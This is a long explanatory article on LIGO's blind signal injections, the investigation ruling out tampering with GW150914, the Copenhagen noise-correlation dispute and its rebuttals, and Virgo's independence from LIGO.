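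The teams could have tested their programs with open injections, but apparently they hadn't tested the programs under realistic conditions until they thought a discovery might depend on it. In 2015, the collaborations reused the Big Dog's checklist and adapted its detection committee. Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days of that work as surprisingly calm.

The rehearsal did not settle whether the collaborations should wait for a second merger before claiming a detection. When the real signal arrived, some members argued again for waiting. They had lost this argument in 2011, but that vote concerned the older detectors, and nobody yet had much experience with the noise in the new ones. A weaker candidate in October and a clear second detection in December ended the dispute. Without them, the unanimous 2011 vote might have carried less weight than its supporters hoped.

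There were also real costs:

- **Time.** The Equinox event took 18 months to resolve and the Big Dog six. Some of that work was useful later, but the members could have spent part of it on improving the searches.
- **Morale.** Kanner and Weinstein recall working as hard as they had ever worked while swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion, never knowing whether it was all a joke. They toasted their success in Arcadia, but found it "a strange, hollow feeling".
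- **Other people's telescopes.** Astronomers took images of an empty patch of sky, in the wrong direction.
- **Trust.** Once people know that colleagues may plant signals, they can suspect any candidate, and in 2015 some members doubted even an assurance that nobody had injected GW150914.

The secrecy was also fragile. According to an internal LIGO document on GW150914, blind injections are "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find the evidence. Fong and colleagues did much the same, with permission, once they knew which recording to check. The Big Dog test therefore depended on hundreds of tired people resisting a quick way to find out whether their work was pointless. One person who looked and kept quiet might not have changed the vote, but a rumour could have ruined the test.

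Perhaps the most important limitation of planted signals is that they can test whether a collaboration misses real waves, but not whether it would announce false ones. If the envelope had been empty in March 2011, the members would have published without knowing from the exercise whether the event was a wave, a rare accident, or a fault none of them had thought of. Time slides and environmental sensors address that question, and the blind injections tested only whether people used them in an orderly way.

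There were also too few injections to show how reliable the collaborations were. Of the three planted signals that the analysts had a chance to judge, they claimed one, declined to claim another, and learned too soon that the third was planted. The injections did expose several faults in the procedure.

### Why the programme ended

Advanced LIGO made no blind injections in its first observing run and had no plans for any in later runs. Biwer and colleagues state this without giving a reason. Timing is part of the explanation for the first run. The signal GW150914 arrived on 14 September 2015, four days before observing was due to begin, during engineering tests in which the rules allowed no blind injections. The software for hardware injections was still under development, and nobody had convened a team to make blind ones. Kanner and Weinstein think such a team might have been active if the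 signal had come a few days later.

After that, there was much less reason to rehearse. The exercises had prepared the collaborations for a first detection, and they now had a real one to practise on. Weinstein points out that the first event is the only one analysts have to judge without any estimate of how often real signals occur. By the fourth run, the detectors were picking up mergers so often that the committees no longer needed fake ones to stay in practice.

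The drawbacks, however, would have grown. Every planted signal would have cast doubt on the real ones around it and sent astronomers searching for light from a source that did not exist. LIGO continued open injections but never revived the blind programme. These considerations probably explain why, though Biwer and colleagues don't say so.

### Salt in dark-matter experiments

Physicists searching for dark matter also plant false signals, using a method that avoids some of these drawbacks. LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), an experiment in a former gold mine in South Dakota, uses a tank of liquid xenon to look for the tiny flashes that hypothetical particles called WIMPs would cause by striking xenon nuclei. Its software mixes false events, known as salt, into the recorded data, and the analysts learn which events are salt only after they have fixed their selection rules. In 2024, LZ reported that it had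 found no WIMPs in 280 days of data searched this way. Salt tests less than a blind injection does, because nothing happens in the xenon, but physicists can easily add many such events and remove them all before anyone drafts a discovery paper. Salting does not remove the need for judgement afterwards. When physicists on LUX, a predecessor of LZ, took out their salt, they found a few strange events that their rules did not cover, and had to add new rules after seeing the data, much as LIGO's analysts had done with the aeroplane.

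## Could GW150914 itself have been a planted signal?

When LIGO's members first heard about GW150914, many assumed that a colleague had planted it, because planted signals turned up in the data regularly and a real one never had. The observing run was still four days away, and David Reitze, the executive director of the LIGO Laboratory, had been telling people to expect nothing before 2017 or 2018. The signal also looked suspiciously clear. Rainer Weiss, who first suggested building LIGO, said most of them had thought it would take a lot of computing to extract a signal from the noise. These recollections come from Nicola Twilley's 2016 article in The New Yorker, which The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2018) reprints with notes.

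No blind injections were under way. Members knew which four colleagues were responsible for them, and the four swore that they had nothing to do with the signal. Marco Drago, the first person to notice it, thought the denials might be part of the test. Reitze, one of the four, worried instead that somebody had faked the signal maliciously.

Staff could quickly rule out an ordinary injection, because even a blind one leaves a trace in the recorded data, and they found none. A bug in the injection program was producing a small click every 20 seconds, but the nearest click was more than four seconds from the event.

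The LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration added that nobody running the official system could have made a credible blind injection at the time. To imitate a wave, an injector needs an inverse filter to work out which drive signal will produce the right movement. The filter compensates for distortion by the electronics and the pendulum, and nobody had yet calculated one for Livingston. That is good evidence against an accident or a forgotten test, but weaker evidence against malice, because a skilled insider could have calculated the filter privately.

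### Five explanations

Matthew Evans, in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, an internal LIGO note, listed what remained once staff had excluded the standard methods of injection:

1. The signal was a gravitational wave.
2. Something in the environment disturbed both observatories at once.
3. The hardware at both sites malfunctioned, or somebody had tampered with it.
4. It was a rogue injection, a false signal that entered the digital control system in a non-standard way, through malice or a software bug.
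5. Somebody added the signal to the data files after they had left the control system.

The environmental sensors had already made the second explanation very unlikely. An ordinary malfunction is also unlikely, because a lost data sample or an overloaded converter doesn't produce the rising tone of a merger. Unrelated malfunctions at the two sites would coincide only by chance, and time slides estimate how often that happens. That left deliberate tampering, or software that somehow acted at both sites together.

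### Following the signal around the loop

Evans tested the fourth explanation using the control system that holds the detector's arms in place. A real wave changes the light at the detector's output, where two photodetectors measure it. Electronics digitize their readings, which pass through a chain of digital filters and then go to the devices that push on the mirror and its pendulum. Computers record the signal at many points along the way.

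Everything after the photodetectors is therefore a known calculation from their readings. If p₁ and p₂ are the two readings, the signal at any later point should be

s(t) = a ∗ p₁(t) + b ∗ p₂(t)

Here a and b are the combined filters between each photodetector and that point, and ∗ means passing the reading through the filter. If someone adds a signal partway along the chain, the recorded s will no longer match the calculated s beyond the place where it was added.

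Evans compared the two for 30 recorded signals and found no sign of an addition. The calculation was imperfect halfway up the pendulum, where other control signals enter to keep the mirror aligned and damp its swinging, but it would still have revealed an injection large enough to cause the event. The monitors on the drive to the test mass itself were of little use because the computers saved their readings only 256 times a second.

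The event also appeared consistently in both photodetectors and vanished when staff subtracted one detector's output from the other's, as it should if the signal was really in the light.

### Would the test have caught a fake?

In early October, staff injected signals resembling GW150914, and Evans ran the same test on two of them. For the first, staff used the electrostatic drive, the electrodes behind the mirror, and added the waveform inside the digital loop. The recorded signals matched the calculation up to the point where the waveform entered and clearly differed from it after that point.

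It is hard to see how such an injection could be made less obvious. Above 40 Hz, the control system reacts only weakly to mirror movement, so the drive needed to create a fake event is always larger than the system's normal reaction to a real one. The filters also remove almost everything at certain frequencies, and Andrew Lundgren, another LIGO physicist, pointed out that an injected waveform would put power back at those frequencies.

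The second injection used the photon calibrator and passed the loop test. The calibrator's laser pushes on the mirror from outside the loop, so the photodetectors register the movement as they would a gravitational wave, and every later signal follows from it as expected. However, the calibrator has its own light sensor, which clearly showed the injection. On 14 September, that sensor had recorded only the usual calibration tones.

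The two results show that the loop test excludes signals added to the loop after the photodetector readings, which covers most software faults and the obvious ways to cheat. It can't distinguish a gravitational wave from a push on the mirror or from a false signal added to the photodetector readings, so the investigators needed other evidence to rule those out.

### Altering the files

To fake the signal by changing the recorded data afterwards, rather than by moving a mirror, a forger would have had to change more than 30 versions of it, each with the right filtering, and staff had altered some of the filters only weeks earlier. *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015) describes how the data go from each observatory to two storage systems and a third system that distributes them, with automatic checks that the copies agree. The forger would have had to replace the files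 at Hanford, Livingston and Caltech at the same time, then erase the traces from logs stored elsewhere.

A colleague whom Evans calls only "AL" suggested a cleverer plan. The forger could inject the signal with the photon calibrator, which would automatically make all the signals in the loop correct, and then alter only the few channels that record what the calibrator did. This avoids most of the work of faking 30 signals, so the number of copies is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The forger would still have to get past the security on the stored files.

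### The gaps the investigators found

LIGO's instrument report of October 2015 describes a "hole" in the monitoring of the electrostatic drive. The test sockets on the front panel of the drive's electronics are always active, so somebody could have plugged in a device and played a waveform into the mirror on one arm. The drive's monitors weren't sensitive enough to register a signal of the size needed.

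The best evidence against a planted signal came from inspecting the equipment. Staff inspected the end stations at Livingston on 22 September and at Hanford on 29 September, 8 and 15 days after the event. Their photographs show nothing plugged into the sockets. The photographs would not have shown a device hidden inside the electronics boxes, so staff later opened them and compared the electronics with the original circuit diagrams. They had put seals on the Livingston boxes and found the seals intact after the run. Landry and O'Reilly (2016) report in *LLO, LHO site status for GW150914* that neither site had any unexplained hardware.

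None of this rules out a device that somebody removed before the first inspection. To assess that possibility, the investigators relied on records of who had been where. Only the control-room operators were on site when the signal arrived, although a two-person team had left Livingston about 20 minutes earlier and another worker had left Hanford about 30 minutes earlier. Someone using a device with a timer could have been away at that moment, so later visits matter more. Managers restricted access soon after the discovery, and every door at Hanford's end stations creates an electronic record. At Livingston, people could enter with a key without leaving such a record, but microphones and tilt sensors would have registered a visit to the experimental areas. Livingston's electronics bays had no card readers either. One expert went in on 15 September to fetch a spare part and logged the visit,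 but Landry and O'Reilly acknowledge that others might have gone in without logging theirs.

The instrument report also considers a laser shining on a mirror through a window in the vacuum chamber. It dismisses this because moving the mirror enough would take a force of 3 nanonewtons, or about 1 W of varying light. Those figures appear to be wrong. The report gives the movement as 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m at 100 Hz, and in its earlier photon-calibrator example, about 10 mW of light, pushing with less than 0.07 nanonewtons, was enough to move the mirror that far. Some laser pointers are that powerful, so the power needed does not rule out a laser. The evidence against a hidden laser is the same as the evidence against a hidden music player. Nobody found one, and somebody would have had to install and remove it at both sites.

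The software was the other weak point. In October, staff had confirmed that the detectors were running the expected code, but nobody had read through it to look for malicious instructions. By January, they had read the most important part, the program that handles the photodetector readings, line by line. Whitcomb (2016) reports in *Report of the Detection Committee* that they found nothing suspicious. The latest changes to that program were the calibration updates that the programmers had intended. The computers' records showed no suspicious logins.

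The remaining possibility was that a second, hidden program could have run alongside the official one, added a waveform to the photodetector readings, and then deleted itself. Such a fake would pass the loop test, and it wouldn't need an inverse filter for the mirror's drive because nothing would have to push the mirror. In September 2015, LIGO didn't keep the logs that could have excluded this scenario. The hidden program would have had to change the readings 16,384 times a second without disturbing the official program's timing, and there was no sign of such a disturbance. The committee called the scenario "utterly implausible" but acknowledged that it could not rule it out with complete certainty.

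### What a conspirator would have needed

Evans worked through the easiest plan he could think of, which was to hide programmable music players in the electrostatic drives. A conspirator would have needed:

- a realistic merger waveform, and a version of it corrected for each site's electronics, which differed in ways recorded only in the staff logbook;
- devices that could start playing at the right moment to within about a millisecond;
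- a few hours alone with the equipment at each site to install them, and a few more to remove them;
- a way to avoid the door records and sensors, or accomplices who had a reason to be there.

Very few people travel to both sites and spend long hours with the equipment. Evans wrote that he knew nobody who could do all of it and concluded that faking the signal would have required a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people.

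Weiss, Reitze and a few others asked who knew both the apparatus and the search programs well enough to plant a signal, and came up with four names. "We grilled those guys," Weiss told Twilley. "And no, they didn't do it." The physicist Janna Levin recalled in an interview with Gizmodo that Weiss had told her the team went through every way to inject a false signal and tried to do it themselves.

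The interviews are the weakest part of the case against a planted signal. A guilty person would also have denied planting it, and the investigators could only guess at motives. The committee also considered a conspiracy less likely because the suspects would have been "highly trusted colleagues", which would not persuade an outsider. One person with administrator access to the computers at both sites could conceivably have installed the hidden program alone. The physical and digital evidence is much stronger. It leaves only a few ways to plant the signal, and each requires somebody to have done a difficult job perfectly and left no trace.

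LIGO's record suggests that planting a convincing signal is difficult. The official injectors had permission, proper equipment and no need to avoid the door logs, yet in 2010 they used an outdated waveform and got a sign wrong. The unrecorded injection of June 2007 ended with a jolt. Evans told colleagues who found GW150914 suspiciously perfect that general relativity has a better track record than hardware injections, and that a signal that disagreed with the theory would have been more suspicious.

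### Do later detections settle it?

The first further evidence against a planted signal came from GW151226, which arrived on 26 December 2015. By then, LIGO was keeping the logs it had lacked for GW150914, and only approved software was running. Staff had also restarted the relevant computers at both sites since September, which would have cleared any program left in memory. GW151226 doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the September data, but it does show that the detectors could record a merger while LIGO was monitoring the most worrying route for tampering.

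Later signals also make a fake less likely. In 2015, nobody knew how often pairs of black holes merged, and the two in GW150914 were heavier than most people had expected. A forger would have had to invent a source that later turned out to be common. *GW250114* (2025) reports that black holes of 30 to 40 solar masses with little spin are unusually frequent among the mergers detected since. It describes a signal from January 2025 in which two black holes with a total of about 66 solar masses merged into one of about 63, compared with 65 and 62 for GW150914. *Ten years of gravitational-wave astronomy* (2025) calls the newer signal a "twin" of the first, though its SNR was up to 80, compared with 24.

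The known merger rate also makes the early arrival less suspicious. *Ten years of gravitational-wave astronomy* puts the rate for black holes at 14 to 26 a year per cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on each side. GW150914 came from roughly 400 megaparsecs away. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 0.27 cubic gigaparsecs, so it should contain four to seven mergers a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 in the 16 days of data the analysts used. Not all of those would be as heavy or as loud as GW150914, so LIGO was lucky to detect it so early, but that luck alone is not enough reason to suspect a fake.

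It is much easier to believe that GW150914 was the first of many real signals than that the later ones are fakes too. A hoax would have had to continue for a decade, through changes of staff, software and hardware. The twin is not much help in ruling this out, because Virgo was down for maintenance and only Hanford and Livingston detected it. *GWTC-5.0* (Abac and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest part of the catalogue, which comes from a run in which Virgo was also observing. To fake any signal strong enough to register there, the conspirators would have needed somebody in Italy as well.

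## Was the noise in the two LIGO detectors correlated?

Time slides can't reveal noise that reaches both sites together, so LIGO's false-alarm rate for GW150914 would mean little if the noise at Hanford and Livingston was correlated. In June 2017, five physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen reported signs of such a correlation in LIGO's public data.

### The Copenhagen critique

A detector's output d(t) is the sum of any gravitational wave and the noise. Subtracting the best estimate of the wave, h(t), leaves the residual:

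r(t) = d(t) − h(t)

If the estimate is good, the residual is just noise, and the Hanford residual should be unrelated to the one at Livingston, 3,000 km away.

Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017), in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, tested this by sliding a short stretch of the Hanford residual, H, past the Livingston residual, L. After subtracting the average from each, they calculated the correlation at every delay τ up to 10 milliseconds either way:

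C(τ) = Σ H(t + τ) L(t) / √( Σ H(t + τ)² × Σ L(t)² )

C is 1 if the two stretches have the same shape, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the other turned upside down. GW150914 reached Livingston 6.9 milliseconds before Hanford and appeared upside down there relative to Hanford, so C is negative at that delay.

The residuals were correlated much like the signal. In the 40 milliseconds where the signal was strongest, their correlation reached −0.81 at a delay of about 7 milliseconds. In a second version of the test, the team subtracted the waveform before filtering the data, and the correlation was −0.88. With the signal still in the data, it was −0.96.

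Creswell and colleagues had other evidence too:

- The residuals of the next two events they examined, GW151226 and GW170104, were also most strongly correlated near the delays of the signals themselves.
- The GW150914 residuals matched at the same 7 milliseconds in two other places, a "precursor" about a tenth of a second before the peak and an "echo" shortly after it. The team put the significance of these matches at about 0.5%.
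- Steady calibration tones near 35 Hz, which differ between the sites, also lined up when the team shifted the Livingston data by 7 milliseconds and inverted them.
- A Fourier transform splits data into waves of different frequencies, each with a phase that gives its position in its cycle. In random noise the phases should be scattered, but here they formed clear patterns.

The team concluded that nobody had yet clearly separated the signal from the noise. They thought the result might be only a minor change to the waveform, but Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that they also thought the problem could call the entire discovery into question.

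### Phases and calibration tones

The phase patterns were the easiest to explain. A Fourier transform treats a stretch of data as a loop, with the last point next to the first. If the values at the two ends don't match, the jump between them affects many frequencies at once and lines up their phases. Analysts normally prevent this by windowing, which means fading the data smoothly to zero at both ends.

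Ian Harry, a LIGO physicist, showed the effect with artificial noise in *A Response to "On the time lags of the LIGO signals"*. He generated 128 seconds of random noise with the same spectrum as LIGO's and cut 32 seconds out of the middle. The phases of that piece formed an even stronger pattern than those of the real data. Martin Green and John Moffat, who work at the Perimeter Institute in Canada and have no direct ties to LIGO, reproduced the Copenhagen pattern in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data* (2017) by leaving out the windows. The pattern vanished when they put the windows back. They also added up the correlations between the detectors over 255 overlapping stretches of data and found no sign of a connection.

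Creswell and colleagues had acknowledged that the patterns might be numerical artefacts. They argued in an appendix that windowing would not be enough, because huge low-frequency peaks were present throughout the record. Green and Moffat's result is strong evidence against that argument.

The calibration tones are weak evidence for a different reason. A tone near 35 Hz repeats about every 28 milliseconds, so two such tones will usually be mirror images at some delay within the 20-millisecond range the team searched. A timing error of a millisecond barely weakens the match. The team also had to reduce the lower limit of their filter from 35 to 30 Hz to keep one of the tones in the data.

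Harry adds that steady tones would not invalidate the time slides, because they remain after the data are shifted. The Copenhagen paper itself supports this point. All four tones have frequencies that are whole multiples of 0.1 Hz, so their pattern repeats every 10 seconds. LIGO shifted the data in steps of 0.1 seconds, so one shift in every hundred, or more than 100,000 in total, restored the exact alignment that worried the critics. But this argument doesn't apply to a single disturbance that reached both sites during the event, which is what the correlated residuals seemed to suggest.

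Harry at first couldn't reproduce that correlation. Creswell and colleagues replied in *Comments on our paper, 'On the time lags of the LIGO signals'* (2017) that his script contained several errors and reproduced their result once these were fixed. Harry had offered a second explanation, that some of the real signal might remain in the residuals because LIGO's waveform did not match it perfectly.

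### The waveform in the figure

The second explanation turned out to be the important one. The waveform in the first figure of LIGO's discovery paper was a computer simulation that somebody had matched to the data by eye, for illustration. Creswell and colleagues used the data behind that figure and mistook the waveform for the best fit.

Suppose the true signal differs from the subtracted waveform by δ(t). Then δ is in both residuals, with the same delay as the signal, even if the noise at the two sites is completely independent. Even a small error can matter. At 150 Hz, a waveform mistimed by 0.1 milliseconds leaves behind a wave about 9% as tall as the signal. The Copenhagen team had found that making the waveform 10% larger or smaller changed almost nothing, but this did not test for errors in its timing or shape.

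Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, first confirmed the critics' result, finding a correlation of −0.799 near 7 milliseconds. When they repeated the calculation with a better, fitted waveform, the correlation weakened to −0.369.

To see how unusual these values were, they ran the same test on about 100,000 samples of simulated noise and about 10,000 samples of real data from the minutes around the event. Noise produced a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, at delays of 6.5 to 7.5 milliseconds about 0.1% of the time for the figure's waveform and 40% of the time for the fitted one. The simulated and real noise gave very similar distributions.

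A correlation of −0.369 is not much larger than chance would typically produce, because the test used only 20 milliseconds of data at a time. Data limited to frequencies between 35 and 350 Hz contain roughly 2 × 315 × 0.02 ≈ 13 independent values in that time, so chance correlations of about 1/√13 ≈ 0.28 are normal. When Nielsen and colleagues tripled the window's length, started it 5 milliseconds earlier, or used a narrower range of frequencies, the signal's correlation peak stayed at 7 milliseconds, while the peak in the residuals moved or changed sign.

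The critics had chosen their short window after looking at the data. They called it "optimal", and the correlation was much weaker in some of the longer windows they tried. In *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise*, Green and Moffat told Quanta Magazine that the correlation at 7 milliseconds disappeared if they held the Hanford data still and slid the Livingston data instead. They thought the Copenhagen method could produce a peak at almost any delay.

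This probably exaggerates the role of the window. Nielsen and colleagues used the same window and still found that noise would rarely produce the critics' result, so the published residuals contained a real correlation. The best explanation is leftover signal, because a better waveform removed most of the correlation. Duncan Brown, one of Nielsen's co-authors, thought both the figure and the critics' method were at fault.

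### The dispute in the press

In early November 2018, New Scientist put the critique on its cover, with a headline about "grave doubts" over LIGO's discovery (*Grave Wave Doubts?*, 2018). LIGO (2018) responded that the critics had misunderstood its public data and how to treat them, and that it had full confidence in its results.

The Copenhagen group replied in the Niels Bohr Institute's *Statement regarding LIGO's response to the New Scientist* (2018). It asked where the correct residuals were, if the published ones were only for illustration, and why LIGO hadn't released them. It also asked LIGO to identify any error in the group's programs and to name someone who could speak for the collaboration. The group said it had never denied that there was a signal distinct from detector noise, and doubted only that merging black holes had caused it. This position was narrower than that of the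 2017 paper, which had said the distinction between signal and noise was not yet clear.

The question about the files was fair. Green and Moffat quote a note on LIGO's data website saying that its simulated waveforms were not tuned to match the signals precisely, but a reader of the discovery paper could easily have missed it. Brown told Quanta Magazine that if LIGO had done anything wrong, it was "not making it crystal-clear that pieces of that figure were illustrative". He had left the collaboration that year, so he was not speaking for it. Andrew Jackson, who led the Copenhagen group, accused LIGO's scientists of misconduct.

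Nielsen and colleagues published their own residuals and waveform, which in practice answered the request. But they were not complete outsiders. *Gravitational Wave Controversy Updates* (2018) describes all four as present or former LIGO members, though a reader replied that they had all left. Anyone can easily check their most important point by subtracting their waveform from the public data. They also point out that LIGO never used the correlation of residuals to calculate the significance of GW150914.

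LIGO and Virgo responded at greater length in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019), which explains the noise and analysis methods and addresses the criticisms. By then the two collaborations had detected eleven events.

### The critics' last answer

Jackson, Liu and Naselsky (2019), in *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates*, objected to the new waveform. It came from a set of 37,240 that all fitted the data well, but one of its black holes was spinning at 98% of the maximum possible rate, faster than in 99.6% of the others. When they adjusted the waveform to fit the 0.2 seconds around the signal, the correlation strengthened again, to between −0.5 and −0.6.

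They also thought Nielsen and colleagues had asked the wrong question. A coincidence with the signal should have the right sign and be strongest at the right delay. If all delays within 10 milliseconds are equally likely, the chance of a peak landing within Δt milliseconds of the signal's is

p = 2Δt/20.

Before the adjustment, Δt was just under 0.4 milliseconds, so p was about 4%. Afterwards it was 0.06 milliseconds, and p was below 1%.

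The objection about spin is less serious than it sounds. Very different spins can produce almost the same waveform, as Jackson and colleagues emphasise, and only the waveform matters for the subtraction. Their adjustment moved the Livingston waveform by an eighth of a millisecond and enlarged both waveforms by about 2%. The match with the data improved only from 0.893 to 0.894 at Hanford and from 0.842 to 0.844 at Livingston. If a change this small can raise the correlation of the residuals by a third or more, that correlation is a poor guide to whether the noise is connected.

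Even a probability below 1% would not show that the noise was correlated. It would be evidence against the residuals containing only independent noise, but leftover signal would also produce a peak at the 7-millisecond delay. Jackson and colleagues demonstrated this themselves by adding an artificial signal to 50 stretches of real LIGO noise and subtracting a slightly different waveform. The mismatch usually strengthened the correlation at that delay.

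The precursor and echo are harder to dismiss in this way, because the waveform is weak there and subtracting it makes little difference. The critics scanned half a second, which holds 25 separate windows. If noise matches that well in one window out of 200, the chance of finding a match in that half-second was about one in eight. Two matches are more surprising, but Green and Moffat's longer search found no general correlation between the detectors' noise, and two brief matches in the noise would not explain a signal as strong as GW150914.

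Jackson and colleagues are right that uncorrelated residuals do not prove that a waveform is correct. A fit can also absorb some of the noise. Green and Moffat found evidence of this when they added LIGO's waveform to other stretches of noise and tried to recover it. The recovered signals generally matched the waveform less well than the real event did, presumably because LIGO had fitted the waveform to the real event's noise as well as its signal.

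### Residuals of louder signals

A louder signal allows a better test because an error in the waveform leaves a larger residual, while ordinary noise stays about the same. GW250114, detected in January 2025, closely resembled GW150914 but had a signal-to-noise ratio at least three times as high.

The collaborations now test residuals with BayesWave, which models any pattern shared by the detectors as a combination of short wavelets, without a merger template. *GWTC-4.0* describes the procedure in its 2026 tests of general relativity. Analysts subtract the best-fitting waveform and calculate an upper limit, at 90% probability, on the SNR of any pattern the detectors still share. They then calculate the same limit for stretches of noise near the event. The p-value is the fraction of those stretches with a limit at least as high as the event's.

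For GW250114, the limit was 6.86 and the p-value 0.34, according to *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025). In simulated noise, the limit is usually below about 5, as *Investigating the relation between gravitational wave tests of general relativity* (2021) reports for three detectors. But a third of the real noise around GW250114 gave a higher limit than the event did. Taking the signal's SNR as 75, the match between the waveform and the full signal is at least

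75 / √(75² + 6.86²) ≈ 0.996.

If the waveform for GW150914 had been equally accurate, the leftover SNR would have been at most about 2, too low to stand out from the noise.

*From Source Properties to Strong-Field Tests* (2025) used a different waveform model and also found no detectable discrepancy in GW250114. *A Catalog-Wide Study of Gravitational-Wave Residuals in GWTC-4 and GWTC-5* (2026) subtracted two further models, and what remained looked like ordinary noise. The tests in *GWTC-5.0* gave p-values of 0.12 and 0.42 for two signals from 2024. *GW240925 and GW250207* (2026) found no excess for two more recent signals, however the analysts treated calibration errors.

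Some researchers are still examining correlations directly. *Inter-detector correlations in LIGO-Virgo strain* (2026) compares each of several events, including GW190521, with 200 reference curves. Its p-values are local (not corrected for the number of places searched), so an occasional low one would not be surprising.

Residual tests would miss a disturbance that reached both sites and looked like a merger, because the fitted waveform would remove it along with any real signal. A limit of about 7 also allows shared noise that could matter for weak candidates, such as the one from October 2015 with a combined SNR of 9.6. The environmental sensors, and detectors other than LIGO's, are better protection against both problems.

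## How independent is Virgo from LIGO?

Virgo stands about 8,000 km from the LIGO detectors, and a different team built it. That makes it the best available protection against a disturbance that reaches both LIGO sites. But a second instrument only helps against mistakes it doesn't share, and LIGO and Virgo could share several kinds:

- One disturbance might reach every site.
- Detectors of similar design might have the same fault.
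- An error in a common calibration standard would make all the readings wrong by the same factor.
- A bug in a shared search program might turn noise from any detector into a candidate.
- If the theory behind the waveforms is wrong, it is wrong for every detector.
- The same people might misjudge all the data.

Two detectors can be independent in some of these senses and not in others.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

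Suppose each of two detectors gives a false signal with probability 0.001. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001², or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that fools both at once. The shared cause then has probability 0.0001, which leaves about 0.0009 for each detector's separate errors. The chance that both are wrong becomes

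0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001008,

or about 1 in 10,000. The shared cause has made a joint error a hundred times more likely, and it accounts for nearly all of the total. Physicists who halved the separate errors would only lower the total to 0.0001002. Time slides don't help either, because they estimate only the second term.

The value of a third detector depends on whether the shared cause of error affects it too. If it always does, the chance that all three detectors are wrong stays near 1 in 10,000. If it does so one time in ten, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. If the third detector is immune and has only its own errors, with probability 0.001, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 million. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why physicists should care how a new detector differs from the old ones.

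### Two detectors in one vacuum system

In the 2000s, Hanford had two detectors, one with 4 km arms and one with 2 km arms. They shared a vacuum system, and their beam splitters and nearest mirrors stood close together, so a coincidence between them was weak evidence of a gravitational wave. For example, the aircraft that produced the false event of 2003 disturbed both detectors.

GstLAL's noise calculation assumes that noise is independent between detectors, so Fong and colleagues left out the smaller Hanford detector when they searched the data from 2005 to 2010 again. For 22 days, only that detector and Livingston had been running. The original searches counted those days as two-detector time, while the new search counted them as Livingston alone.

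The pair was still useful for rejecting candidates. Both detectors were in the same place and pointed the same way, so a real wave should have produced the same strain in each, and the distances to the source estimated from each should have matched. Goggin (2008), in *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns*, describes a search that discarded coincidences when the two distances disagreed too much. Agreement was much weaker evidence for a signal than disagreement was against one, since a shared disturbance might also have made the detectors agree.

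### What Virgo shares with LIGO

Virgo is most independent of LIGO in its location. Its weather, ground motion and power supply have little to do with those at the LIGO detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, although radio waves from a huge lightning strike could reach all three sites.

The hardware is partly independent. When Virgo joined LIGO in 2017, its mirrors hung from steel wires, while LIGO's hung from glass fibres. But both are laser interferometers with kilometre-long arms and fused-silica mirrors, and their engineers borrow from each other. According to *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run*, Virgo's current procedure for bringing its mirrors to their working positions follows LIGO's. The program that automates it is also derived from one designed for LIGO. A bug in the shared code seems unlikely to produce a signal that looks like a merger, but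 it could cause similar problems at Virgo and both LIGO sites.

Virgo's calibration has been more independent of LIGO's at some times than at others. In 2017, LIGO calibrated its detectors with light pressure and Virgo used electromagnetic actuators, so the two relied on different forces. Virgo later checked its photon calibrators against LIGO's gold standard, which removed a bias but tied the observatories to one reference. Bhattacharjee, Lecoeuche and colleagues (2020), in *Fiducial displacements with improved accuracy for the global network*, explain that a common reference reduces errors in the detectors' relative calibration, which matter most when astronomers compare detectors to locate a source. In O4, Virgo switched to gravity as its primary calibration force, which restored much of the independence.

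The analysis is much less independent. The collaborations pool their data and analyze it with the same pipelines. Since the Big Dog exercise, they have also shared code libraries, so a mistake in one library can affect every result that relies on it.

Virgo and LIGO also share the waveform theory. For the merger GW170814, analysts used two waveform models that different groups had developed but had tuned to partly overlapping sets of computer simulations. The philosopher Jamie Elder has described a related circularity, in which physicists have to trust the models to interpret a signal but can test the models only on signals from the same kind of source. Adding Virgo doesn't remove the circularity, because analysts compare its data with the same waveforms. Removing it would take a different kind of evidence, such as light from the source or a search that uses no templates.

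Virgo's people are the hardest part to classify. Virgo is a separate organisation with its own by-laws and more than 1,000 members at 175 institutions (Bizouard, 2026, *Status of Virgo*). Its members know their own instrument and can veto its data. But they sign the main discovery papers jointly with LIGO's members, including the one on GW150914, which was detected when Virgo wasn't running. The two groups also reached a joint verdict on the Big Dog. A joint verdict draws on more expertise than either group has alone, but it gives outsiders one opinion instead of a possible two.

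### GW170814

Virgo had been observing with LIGO for two weeks when it recorded its first merger, on 14 August 2017. *GW170814* (Abbott 2017) describes the merger of two black holes of about 31 and 25 solar masses. The signal reached Livingston first, Hanford about 8 milliseconds later, and Virgo about 14 milliseconds after Livingston. The final analysis gave signal-to-noise ratios of 14.8 at Livingston, 9.7 at Hanford and 4.8 at Virgo.

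An SNR of 4.8 would attract no attention by itself, since PyCBC's trigger threshold in O1 was 5.5. But the analysts already knew from LIGO when to look, and they searched Virgo's data for the waveform that best fitted LIGO's. Using 5,000 seconds of data around the event, they estimated a 0.3% chance that Virgo's noise would produce a peak that high within the time a wave could take to travel between the detectors. If a disturbance confined to the United States had caused the LIGO signal, Virgo's noise would have had to produce such a peak by chance.

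They also compared two explanations of the Virgo data, one in which all three detectors had recorded the same merger and one in which only the LIGO detectors had, while Virgo had recorded random noise. The data were more than 1,600 times as probable under the first. This comparison is less cautious than the 0.3% figure because it assumes that Virgo's noise contained no glitches. Virgo did have a glitch 50 milliseconds after the signal, too late to be part of the same wave.

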